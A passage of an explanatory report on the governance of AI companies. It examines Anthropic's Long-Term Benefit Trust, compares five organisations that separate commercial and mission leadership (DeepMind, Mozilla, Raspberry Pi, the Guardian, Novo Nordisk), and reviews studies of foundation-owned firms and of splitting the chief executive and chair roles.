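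The sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier said this could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Both seem possible, since founders who care about the mission will look for trustees who share their view of it, and those trustees may be slow to notice when that view is mistaken.

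The trust's membership has changed a good deal. The terms of two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, ended in January 2026, when Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. He was still a trustee in July, when Asianet Newsable published *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reported two vacancies when Stubbs arrived in October, so Cuéllar had evidently left after less than a year. Two of the four trustees in office at the offering had therefore served for less than six months. New trustees, however capable, depend more than experienced ones on what the company tells them.

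Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Unlike Paul Christiano, who was a trustee in 2023, none of the four current trustees has made a career in AI research. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. The trustees could fill the fifth seat with someone who has a similar research background.

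Much less is public about how the trust works from day to day. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, but it is unclear what they earn, who sets their pay, or whether they have staff who could check the company's tests. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund belongs to the company, so it does not appear to give the trustees money of their own. A two-to-two split among the four trustees would probably leave every director in place.

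### What the trust has done

Choosing directors is the trust's best-documented work. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique, quotes an Anthropic statement that the trust appointed Kreps. The trust then appointed Hastings in May 2025 and Narasimhan the following April. In Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah attributed the choice of Hastings to his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity.

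The trust seems to prefer people who have run large organisations. A chief executive would find it harder to mislead someone who has done the same job for 25 years, and investors are less likely to panic when such a person asks for a delay. But directors who have spent their careers as chief executives may sympathise with another, and none of the trust's choices is known mainly for work on AI safety.

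The trustees also advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions involving AI's risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The advice is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic follows it or whether the trustees have ever given the company unwelcome advice. OpenAI's safety committee has a slightly better public record, because its chair testified under oath to two formal delays. There is no public sign that Anthropic's trustees have removed a director or that the board has overruled Dario Amodei on a release.

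### How the arrangement could end

If fewer than three of the seven founders are members of Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a further 450 days begin, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' share without paying for it, about 18 months after the process started. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so a hostile buyer of Anthropic's stock could replace only about a third of the board each year.

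Class T stock has no expiry date, but its rules can change. Stokel-Walker reports that a change would need agreement from several parties. Before the offering, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, a power that Fried and Reiter called a "kill switch". If that power survives, the founders' new share could change it considerably.

Suppose, for illustration, that an amendment needed 75 percent of the general vote. If the founders' 50.1 percent counted, public investors, with at most 49.9 percent, could never amend the trust without the founders, but the founders could amend it with half the Class A votes. The new share would protect the trust from impatient investors and leave it more exposed to the founders. If the founders' share did not count, investors would keep the power they had.

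Anthropic says provisions of this kind "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It has also planned for Class T stock reaching someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This is sensible, but a director can follow such provisions and still give the mission little weight.

### Whether the trust is strong enough

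The main argument for Anthropic's arrangement is that the trustees are outsiders. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board, they would not judge their own decisions or vote on whether to replace themselves. They also lose nothing when the share price falls.

Supporters also argue that the structure is stable. After OpenAI dismissed Altman in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. He was right that the trust cannot dismiss a chief executive, because it has no power over employees. But Anthropic's board can, and its staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the company did not want to fall apart, but that what happened at OpenAI could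 happen there too.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued well before the prospectus appeared that the trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that its founding agreement could easily leave it powerless even if nobody intended that. The paper's narrower worry, that anyone who read the agreement would see at once that the trust had no real power, now looks too pessimistic, since the trustees do fill board seats and can remove directors from at least three of them. A milder version of that worry has held up better. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with directors would have to remove them and "may not be able to remove a majority".

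Anthropic replies in its prospectus that the trustees have "sufficient independence to ensure we are striking this balance appropriately". Their lack of a financial stake supports this, but independence does not give them the seventh seat. The company can also argue that its founders have staked their careers on safety, and that spreading control among seven people is safer than giving it to one. The point about spreading control is fair when comparing Anthropic with SpaceX, where Elon Musk has concentrated power. It is less reassuring about a dispute between the trust and the founders, who have worked together for more than five years and may well side with each other.

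The structure therefore protects Anthropic's mission better against public shareholders than against the founders. That may be what the mission needs if the founders are right about the risks, since investors are probably more likely to push the company to cut corners. The trust can object and replace some directors if the founders misjudge a model, but it may not have the votes to stop them. Anthropic could strengthen the trust, without giving the trustees a say in daily management, by letting only the independent directors decide whether to accept its nominee for the seventh seat.

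## What happened in other organisations that divided the two roles?

Anthropic's trustees and founders have not had a public dispute, so outsiders don't know how their arrangement would work under strain. Several older organisations have also separated control of the business from control of the mission, and some have had serious disagreements. The five cases are Google's AI laboratory, a browser maker, a computer maker, a newspaper and a drug company. For each, the main facts are who appoints the commercial leader and the mission leader, what conflict arose, who prevailed and what was lost.

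### DeepMind asked for independence after its sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build AGI. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). After that, Google could choose DeepMind's leaders, and no separate body represented its mission.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The founders believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google ended the talks in April 2021.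 An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but most of its members were Google executives.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with because they had already sold the company to Google, which was paying for its large losses. If they had resigned, Google would have kept the laboratory, its research and probably most of its staff. OpenAI's founders began with a nonprofit and brought in investors later, so when investors wanted more control they had to negotiate with the nonprofit, which already had it. DeepMind's founders tried to create a body with that kind of control only after giving up their shares.

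It is hard to say what harm Google's refusal did. DeepMind kept Google's money, and in 2024 Hassabis and a colleague, John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold2, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise a lot of money elsewhere and might have ended up making the same concessions to investors as OpenAI. Suleyman left Google in 2022, but nothing public ties his departure to the failed talks. The clearest harm is that DeepMind has no outside body that could overrule Google on a release.

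In August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google abolished the laboratory's separate post of chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, became senior vice-president and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive.

This looks a little like a division between a commercial leader and a mission leader, especially as Hassabis plans to work with Pichai on AGI strategy. But Hassabis said his role is to advise the laboratory's leaders, and there is no sign that a chair of Google DeepMind can dismiss Kavukcuoglu or stop a release. Legg, who leads the technical AGI safety teams, is also a Google employee. If Hassabis or Legg disagreed with Kavukcuoglu about a model, Pichai would presumably decide.

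### Mozilla has a head for each body

The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. The Foundation set up the Corporation in August 2005 because nonprofits face limits on the kinds and amounts of revenue they can have, and taxable companies do not, according to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*. The Corporation took over Firefox and relationships with businesses, while the Foundation concentrated on governance and policy.

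The Mozilla Corporation's board chooses its chief executive, and the Mozilla Foundation recruits its own executive director. When Chris Beard was leaving as chief executive, Mozilla announced that Bob Lisbonne was moving from the Foundation's board to the Corporation's, where he would help select a successor. The Foundation therefore influences the commercial leader through the directors of the company it owns, as at OpenAI, but Lisbonne changed boards instead of serving on both.

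Mozilla has also divided the mission leader's work. In a July 2022 job description, the Mozilla Foundation (2022) split the job of its president and executive director, Mark Surman, equally between the sustainability, growth and governance of Mozilla as a whole and the Foundation's philanthropy and advocacy. Nabiha Syed, who previously ran the news organisation The Markup, is now the Foundation's executive director, according to Mozilla's leadership page, and Surman has kept a role across the whole organisation. The OpenAI Foundation could divide its vacant post in a similar way.

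By 2025 Mozilla had several more organisations, including an AI company and a venture fund, each with its own top executive. Mozilla put these five executives and Surman on a new leadership council. It was then still looking for permanent chief executives for the Corporation and the AI company. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who had joined in 2024 to run Firefox, now leads the Corporation. Mozilla describes his job as driving growth, strengthening its market position and making software for people who value openness and control.

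No public fight between the heads of the Mozilla Foundation and the Mozilla Corporation has tested the arrangement. If one broke out, the Foundation would almost certainly win, because it can replace the Corporation's directors. The two sides may work well together, or they may settle their arguments in private. It may also help that a browser company faces fewer choices than an AI company between making a large sale and avoiding a serious danger to the public. The visible drawback is that Mozilla needs a council to keep six leaders working towards the same goals.

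### The Raspberry Pi Foundation sold part of its company

The Raspberry Pi Foundation is a British charity that promotes computing education. In 2012 it set up a company to make its small, cheap computers and put Eben Upton in charge, according to Wikipedia's *Raspberry Pi Holdings plc*. Upton is still chief executive. The charity has its own trustees and management.

Raspberry Pi listed its shares on the London Stock Exchange in June 2024. The Raspberry Pi Foundation sold some of its shares in the company and put the money into an endowment, which it expected to support its educational work for at least ten years. The foundation's income no longer depends entirely on the company's performance or its managers' goodwill. Ben & Jerry's charity relied on annual payments from Unilever and had no such protection when they stopped.

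Before the listing, the Raspberry Pi Foundation told supporters that a legally binding agreement with the company protected the commitment to low-cost computing. That commitment suits a contract because anyone can check whether a cheap computer is still on sale. A promise to release only safe AI models would be much harder to write and enforce, because the parties would have to agree on what counts as safe.

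In April 2026 the Raspberry Pi Foundation (2026) agreed to sell another 10.9 million shares at 550 pence each, raising about £60 million. Arm, the chip designer, bought about £50 million worth. The Foundation also agreed not to sell any more for a year. Its share of the votes fell from 46.6 to 41.0 percent, according to Raspberry Pi Holdings' *Holding(s) in Company* (2026). At the sale price, its remaining shares were worth about £437 million.

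With 41 percent of the shares, the Raspberry Pi Foundation no longer has a formal majority, but it may still have one in practice. Raspberry Pi Holdings (2026) reported that at its June shareholders' meeting about 41 million votes counted towards the re-election of each of two independent directors. These totals can't include the Foundation's 79 million shares. They were probably left out because a British listing rule requires the other shareholders to approve independent directors separately when one holder is this large.

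If the same shareholders turned out for an ordinary vote, the Foundation would cast 79 million of about 120 million votes, or roughly two-thirds. It could then elect any directors it wanted, unless the other shareholders had to approve them separately. But a serious dispute would bring out more voters. The other shareholders have about 114 million votes, so the Foundation would lose if about 70 percent of those were cast against it. Each further sale would lower that percentage.

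One of the two directors, Chris Mairs, is a former trustee of the charity, according to his Raspberry Pi Holdings biography. About 4.3 percent of the votes went against him, compared with 0.2 percent against the other director, Rachel Izzard. Both won easily, and the reason for the difference is not public. In *A vote of thanks to our Trustees*, the Raspberry Pi Foundation's chair welcomed three new trustees for what the chair called a new phase in the charity's relationship with the company.

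The charity and the company have had no public dispute. The Foundation gave up some of its control in return for an endowment. This was probably a good exchange for an educational charity, because much of its mission is teaching children to program, which it can do without running a computer company. The OpenAI Foundation would lose more by the same exchange, because part of its purpose is to oversee what the company builds.

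### The Guardian's trust appoints the editor

The Guardian, a British newspaper, belongs to the Scott Trust, whose job is to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence permanently. In the conclusions of a governance review, the Scott Trust (2021) set out who appoints whom:

- The Trust appoints the editor-in-chief, who alone is responsible for journalism.
- The Trust also appoints the chair of Guardian Media Group, the company that publishes the paper.
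- The company's board appoints the chief executive, who is responsible for commercial and financial strategy.

Of the five organisations, this one has the clearest pair of leaders. The chief executive cannot dismiss the editor or change what the paper publishes, and the editor cannot run the business alone. Both sit on the company's board and answer to it for carrying out the strategic plan. The editor also sits on the Trust's board, while the chief executive attends the Trust's meetings when invited.

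The Trust also manages the endowment and approves major investment plans. After the 2021 review, it decided to keep the endowment more separate from the company's daily finances, so that it would pay for long-term investment and not cover short-term shortfalls. Controlling the money lets the trustees restrain a chief executive without removing anyone. As a result of the review, two trustees with news experience also moved to the company's board. The Trust later chose Charles Gurassa, a former chair of Channel 4, to chair that board, according to InPublishing's *Charles Gurassa appointed as chair of GMG*.

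Journalists at the Guardian have a say in who becomes editor. Katharine Viner, who took over in 2015, had beaten three other candidates in a staff ballot (Poynter, 2015). A ballot gives the mission leader support that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive the directors had dismissed. It could also make an editor reluctant to do something that the paper needs but journalists dislike.

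The arrangement was most awkward when the Trust had to choose its own chair. In December 2014 it named the outgoing editor, Alan Rusbridger, to take over in 2016, according to News Sniffer's *Alan Rusbridger appointed chair of The Scott Trust*. By 2016 the Guardian was losing a lot of money. Rusbridger withdrew after Viner and the chief executive, David Pemsel, made it known that they would prefer someone else. InPublishing's *New chair of the Scott Trust appointed* reported that the job went to Alex Graham, a television producer who had been a trustee since 2012.

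The change made sense, because an editor who had overseen years of heavy spending might have found it hard to supervise the cuts that followed. But the two executives had influenced who would lead the body above them, and they could do so partly because they agreed with each other. Dividing commercial and mission leadership protects a mission body less when both leaders want something the trustees don't.

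The Trust has been firmer with staff. In December 2024 journalists at the Guardian and its Sunday sister paper, the Observer, went on strike over a plan to sell the Observer to Tortoise Media, a much younger company, but the Trust and Guardian Media Group's board approved the sale. The organisation lost some goodwill and several days of work, but the journalists had no wealthy buyer offering to hire all of them at once.

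Some trustees still come from the paper. Jane Martinson, a former head of media at the Guardian who still writes columns for it, joined the Trust in 2025, according to City St George's. Trustees like her understand journalism well, but they may find it harder to criticise former colleagues.

### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Foundation owns about 28 percent of the shares but has 77 percent of the votes, because its special shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one, according to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*. The company's board appoints the chief executive. The Foundation's board elects its own members by a two-thirds majority and picks its chair from among them, under the Foundation's *Articles of Association*.

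Novo Nordisk lost its large lead in weight-loss drugs to the American company Eli Lilly. In May 2025 its board announced that the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had asked for a quicker succession and more influence on the board, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* (2025). Sørensen, the Foundation's chair, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016, gained a place in its boardroom that May and pressed over the summer for a successor to be named quickly. Mike Doustdar took over in August and soon began cutting 9,000 jobs.

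The Foundation and the board then disagreed about who should sit on the board. The directors wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the Foundation wanted broader changes sooner. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two had failed to agree. The directors called a shareholders' meeting, and seven of them, including the chair, Helge Lund, decided not to stand for re-election.

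Sørensen told investors that the old board had perhaps been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma’s board, revealing deep divisions over leadership* reports that an analyst called the intervention "a bit of a coup" and that Sørensen rejected the description. Sørensen also said the Foundation had not wanted the directors to resign and would have liked more time to prepare.

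Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair of the company on 14 November, along with three other new directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Nobody had led the boards of both the company and the Foundation at once before, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025). Some investors protested, including Norway's state investment fund, which held 1.6 percent of the company. Chopping (2026) reported in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* that the fund abstained that day and again in March 2026 over concerns about shareholder protection. Its votes could not have changed the result, because the Foundation held 77 percent of the votes.

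The change took 24 days from the public break to the election, even though the Foundation had a former chief executive ready to take the chair. That is fast for a big company but would be too slow for a mission body trying to stop a release ten days away.

Because of the intervention, the company lost seven experienced directors and, for a few months, most of its independent ones. After the November meeting, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors counted as independent, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. The company planned to have at least four independent directors by March 2026, when shareholders re-elected Sørensen and added three directors. It also appointed Poul Weihrauch, chief executive of the food company Mars, as a board observer and intended to nominate him as a director in 2027 (Novo Nordisk, 2026). Sørensen has said he will stay for two to three years,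 and that the Foundation does not want to govern the company this way in the long run.

The business has improved since. In the third quarter of 2026, sales rose 4 percent and adjusted operating profit rose 27 percent, both at constant exchange rates, according to Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*. Reported operating profit fell 9 percent because the company wrote down the value of a drug in development and some manufacturing assets. The company expected full-year adjusted sales to be within 2 percent of the 2025 figure.

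The new board probably doesn't deserve most of the credit. The old board had appointed Doustdar, though the Foundation was pressing for speed, and he had announced his restructuring in September 2025. The Wegovy pill, which has sold very well, went on sale in January 2026, less than two months after the new directors arrived. Calatayud reported in *Novo Nordisk verkürzt Namen auf Novo* that some investors have also begun to worry about disappointing results from other drugs. The new board may have helped Doustdar move faster, but nobody can know how the old one would have done.

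In this dispute, the mission body was impatient for the company to become more competitive. That fits the Foundation's articles, whose first listed object is to provide a stable basis for the companies' commercial and research activities. A foundation with this purpose has a strong reason to replace directors who let the business decline. The case shows that a foundation can use its voting control to replace directors, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a foundation would use that control to give up a profitable product.

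### Where AI companies differ

AI companies need far more money than these organisations do. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's 2026 sale raised £60 million, whereas Altman has spoken of OpenAI needing hundreds of billions of dollars. Novo Nordisk pays dividends and can finance most of its work from profits, so the Novo Nordisk Foundation has been able to keep its votes for decades. Even so, the Foundation's articles allow it to give up control during a capital increase or a merger if its board thinks this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. Doing so requires two-thirds of the board's votes and the consent of the Danish foundation authority. A Danish foundation may never need this exception, but an AI company could need a similar one within a few years of its founding.

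OpenAI and Anthropic have raised huge sums while a mission body kept the right to choose directors. But investors can ask for changes each time the company raises more money, and if the mission body refuses, the company may fall behind its competitors.

Staff at AI companies can also do more damage by leaving, because a group of AI researchers takes much of what a competitor needs, while scientists who leave Novo Nordisk cannot take its patents or factories. Researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, for example, have joined Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It was valued at $5 billion in September 2026, when it named six new "cofounders", according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

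DeepMind is a partial counterexample, because Google refused its founders' request and still kept two of the three for years afterwards. In 2021, fewer places could have offered them comparable computing power. A company that turned down its best-known researchers in 2026 would probably be taking a larger risk.

A mission body in AI also has a harder decision to make, often in less time. The Guardian can correct an error the next day. Medicines regulators must approve Novo Nordisk's drugs before it can sell them, so the Foundation is not the last check on their safety. OpenAI's safety committee may have to decide within weeks whether a model is too dangerous, using evidence that experts interpret differently.

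### The cases side by side

| Organisation | Who appoints the commercial leader | Who appoints the mission leader | Conflict | Who prevailed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google | Nobody, as there is no separate mission body | Founders sought independent governance until 2021 | Google | No outside check on releases |
| Mozilla | The Corporation's board | The Foundation's board | None in public | Not tested | Effort to coordinate several leaders |
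| Raspberry Pi | The company's board | The charity's trustees | None in public | Not tested | The charity's majority, in return for an endowment |
| The Guardian | The company's board | The Scott Trust appoints the editor | The Trust's planned chair in 2016, and the Observer sale in 2024 | The editor and chief executive in 2016, the Trust in 2024 | A chosen chair in 2016, strikes in 2024 |
| Novo Nordisk | The company's board | The Foundation's board elects its own chair | How much of the company's board to replace, and how fast | The Foundation | Seven directors, and some investors' confidence |

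In each of these organisations, whoever can choose the company's directors has the final say, although the Scott Trust gave way in 2016 when its editor and chief executive both wanted someone else. The mission bodies that still have power had it before any dispute began, and DeepMind's founders could not get it afterwards. The disputes were mostly about people and business performance. No mission body in the five cases stopped its company from selling a profitable product because it was dangerous, which is what people hope the bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic will do.

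## What do studies of many companies find about dividing leadership?

Researchers have compared hundreds of companies at a time to learn whether those that divide leadership usually do better than those that don't, since a single case shows only who won a particular dispute. Nearly all of these studies measure profit, share price or survival, because those figures exist for every company and no comparable figure exists for loyalty to a mission. The studies are therefore more useful for judging whether a company with divided leadership can still run a good business than whether the division protects anyone.

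### Companies that a foundation controls

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies. In figures that Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) collected for *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, foundation-owned companies earned about as much on their shareholders' money from 1982 to 2008 as other Danish companies did. Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because the foundation's directors usually choose their own successors, earn a fixed fee, own no shares in the company and cannot lose their seats in a takeover.

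That comparison may overstate how well foundation-owned companies perform relative to others. Foreign buyers often take over Denmark's most profitable ordinary companies, which then leave its stock exchange and the sample, while foundations generally refuse to sell. Small foundation-owned companies tend to earn less than similar businesses, and large ones tend to earn more.

Foundation-owned companies also last longer. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 of them from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies in each year. They estimated that 30 percent of foundation-owned companies survive past the age of 40, against 10 percent of the others. Part of that gap arises because founders typically hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, so companies that fail young never become foundation-owned.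 A fairer comparison includes only companies that reached 30. Of these, 70 percent of the foundation-owned ones were still operating at 60, compared with 20 percent of the others.

Even this doesn't show that foundation ownership helps companies survive, since founders may give foundations their strongest businesses. A company that merges into a larger one can also be counted as not surviving, though its owners may have sold it at an excellent price. When Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with family-owned ones, they found no clear difference in how often the companies closed or were sold.

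Foundation-owned companies may survive partly because they are cautious about debt. On average, shareholders' money funded 52 percent of assets at foundation-owned companies and 42 percent at other companies. Managers also left foundation-owned companies less often, but that difference disappeared after a year of losses.

In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) studied 296 listed companies outside Denmark from 2001 to 2020, about a third of them foundation-owned. They matched each foundation-owned company with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies' return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything a company owns) was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher, and their market values held up better after the 2008 financial crisis.

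Schröder and Thomsen don't conclude that foundation ownership is better, because they cannot fully separate the effect of the owner from the quality of the company. Founders choose foundation ownership, probably for companies that suit it. However, Schröder and Thomsen point out that the foundations had held their stakes for an average of 44 years, and that few founders could have predicted profits that far ahead.

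Foundations also helped pay for some of this research. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Corrigendum*, a year after publishing the survival study, that nine foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had supported it. Schröder and Thomsen list a similar group of funders. Nothing suggests that the funders shaped the results, but more evidence from researchers without such support would be reassuring.

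### How far the foundation stands from the company

Some Danish foundations have the same board members as the companies they own, and no staff or office of their own. Others have a separate board, their own employees and a building across town. An earlier version of Hansmann and Thomsen's study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called this difference "managerial distance". The theory is that foundation directors who don't also help run the company judge it more as an outside owner would.

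Hansmann and Thomsen measured distance at 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. In every case the foundation held more than half the votes. They gave each company one point for each of these features:

- No more than two of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.
- Private outside investors own some of the company.
- The company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
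- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter names charity in general as a purpose.

A company cannot have both the second feature and the third, so the highest possible score is 5. The average was 2.1.

Each additional point on the score was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, after adjusting for company size, age, industry and year. That is a large difference, since the average return was 5 percent. For a company with $1 billion in assets, it would mean another $11 million of profit a year. Without those adjustments the gap is larger, with average returns of 3.3 percent at a score of 0 and 12.6 percent at a score of 5.

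When Hansmann and Thomsen tested the six features separately, only private outside investors had even a weak statistical link with profit. A company therefore shouldn't expect to earn $11 million just by moving its foundation's office. The features seem to matter together, or else they all reflect something the study didn't measure, such as how seriously a foundation takes its job.

The feature closest to the argument about OpenAI is the overlap between the two boards. Its results do not run in a straight line.

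| Foundation directors who also help direct or manage the company | Share of observations | Average return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Up to a quarter | 16 percent | 9.4 percent |
| A quarter to a half | 17 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Half to three-quarters | 18 percent | 3.9 percent |
| More than three-quarters, but not all | 3 percent | 4.5 percent |
| All | 39 percent | 4.0 percent |

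Companies did best when they shared one or two directors with their foundation, on a typical board of six. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this overlap keeps the foundation informed but still independent. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and none of Anthropic's trustees sits on Anthropic's, so neither company is in the best group. But these averages don't adjust for company size or industry, and the group with no overlap contains only about eight companies. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against complete separation, though it fits the worry that outsiders know too little.

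Profitable companies might have more distance because they can pay for separate offices and attract outside investors. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this with scores from 1998. Companies with higher scores that year earned more in 2003 to 2008, by about 1.3 percentage points per step, but high profits in 1998 did not lead to higher scores later. Hansmann and Thomsen also argue that most structures arose by chance from a founder's family and friendships, because few people in Danish business had thought about the question.

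In a stricter test, Hansmann and Thomsen looked only at changes within each company over the five years, and the link between distance and profit almost vanished. Few companies had changed their structure, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The study shows that companies with more distance earned more, but it leaves open whether a company would earn more by adding distance.

Distance may work partly by making it easier to replace a chief executive. About 6.5 percent of the companies' chief executives left each year. The odds of a change were 1.6 times as high with one more step of distance, which would raise the yearly rate to about 10 percent. The link was stronger at companies with poor profits. Dismissals can't be told apart from retirements in the data, but a mission body worried about being too friendly with management would want to see this pattern.

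Danish law took the opposite approach with savings banks. It let them become companies under foundations, but required a majority of each foundation's directors to come from the bank's own board. Of the 17 that converted after 1988, only six survived to 2009. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011, after the financial crisis and after hearing Hansmann and Thomsen's early results. Banks failed in many countries in those years, so the overlap between boards was probably only one of several reasons so few of the banks survived.

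One result is relevant to the OpenAI Foundation's search for an executive director. About a third of the Danish foundations had their own chief executive, and their companies' return on assets was 2.8 percentage points lower than that of the other foundations' companies, other things being equal. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a full-time foundation chief may come to identify with the company and lead the board to do the same. But one would also expect lower profit if a foundation chief made the company put its purpose first, and the study can't show which explanation is correct.

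### Separating the chief executive from the chair

American companies have argued for decades about whether the chief executive should also chair the board, a smaller division than the one between commercial and mission leadership. A chief executive who does both leads the body that is supposed to supervise them. In 2025, 42 percent of the large companies in the S&P 500 index combined the roles, down from 47 percent in 2020 (Marchis-Mouren, 2026, *CEO/Chair Leadership*). OpenAI's chair is an outsider, while Anthropic's is its president. Only about a fifth of the companies in the broader Russell 3000 index have a chair who, like Anthropic's, is neither the chief executive nor independent.

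The effect of dividing leadership on profit is hard to find. *Integration of Micro and Macro Studies in Governance Research* (2010) concluded that, despite extensive research, there was "virtually no evidence" linking the choice to financial performance. Yu's *CEO Duality and Firm Performance* reviewed 314 studies and traced their conflicting results to differences in how they measured performance, selected companies and accounted for companies choosing their own structure. *Meta-analysis on board independence and CEO duality* (Peng, Mutlu and van Essen, 2025) reported that earlier research on Chinese companies also generally failed to support the case against combining the roles.

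The most important of these problems is that boards choose whether to combine the roles of chief executive and chair. Jayaraman (2021), in *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality*, treats the combined role as something that develops as a board learns about its chief executive and bargains with them. Boards rarely give a new chief executive both roles at the start. In 2025, only three of 65 new chief executives in the S&P 500 became chair at the same time.

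If an independent chair added one percentage point to any company's return on assets, but boards let chief executives also serve as chair only at companies that already earned one point more than the rest, companies with and without an independent chair would report identical returns. A researcher comparing them would find no effect, although every company would do better with an independent chair. The same bias can also make holding both titles appear to have an effect when it has none. *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate* (Tellez, 2026) reports that chief executives who hold both titles stay about three years longer on average, but the second title may protect them or they may have earned it by staying longer.

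Another way to study the question is to follow companies that change. Semadeni and Krause (2013), in *CEO-Board Chair Separation*, examined 309 American companies' decisions to split the roles between 2003 and 2005, and sorted them into three types:

| Type of split | What happens | Number | Reversed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | The old chief executive stays as chair and a new chief executive takes over | 201 | 28 percent |
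| Departure | The old chief executive leaves and two new people take the jobs | 77 | 17 percent |
| Demotion | The chief executive stays but loses the chair to an independent director | 31 | 10 percent |

Apprentice and departure splits made almost no difference to later share returns. Demotions tended to improve returns after a bad year and worsen them after a good one. By the study's estimate, a company whose shares had fallen 4 percent could expect a gain of roughly 6 percent in the year after a demotion. An average over all three types would hide this, because most splits had almost no effect and the gains and losses from demotions partly cancelled out.

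There were only 31 demotions, so a few unusual companies could have changed the result a lot. Share prices that have fallen sharply also tend to recover somewhat whoever chairs the board, although Semadeni and Krause report that demotions had an effect beyond this.

Splits made under outside pressure seem to turn out worse. *CEO and board chair roles* (2011) found that companies that separated the roles because investors demanded it had lower share returns at the announcement and performed worse afterwards. This does not necessarily contradict the result for demotions. Semadeni and Krause found that boards generally weren't responding to poor performance when they split the roles, and suspected that many were following fashion or giving in to activists. Investors may also put pressure on companies whose performance is about to get worse, in which case the decline would have happened without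 the split.

### Two executives of equal rank

A chair and a chief executive have different jobs. Theatres often go further and appoint two executives who both report to the board, an artistic director who chooses the plays and a managing director who looks after the money. Some hospitals similarly pair a senior doctor with an administrator. A company with a head of mission equal in rank to its chief executive would have a similar structure, but research on such pairs has mostly followed a few organisations closely, so it gives no average effect to compare with the Danish figures.

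The old objection to dividing leadership is that nobody is in charge. Semadeni and Krause quote the management theorist Henri Fayol, who compared an organisation with two heads to a monster that has difficulty surviving. Companies seem to treat divided leadership as temporary. Marchis-Mouren cites research in which the outgoing chief executive stayed on as executive chair in roughly half of recent American successions, usually for just over two years. She advises companies to write down which of the two leaders decides what, and to set a date or event that ends the arrangement.

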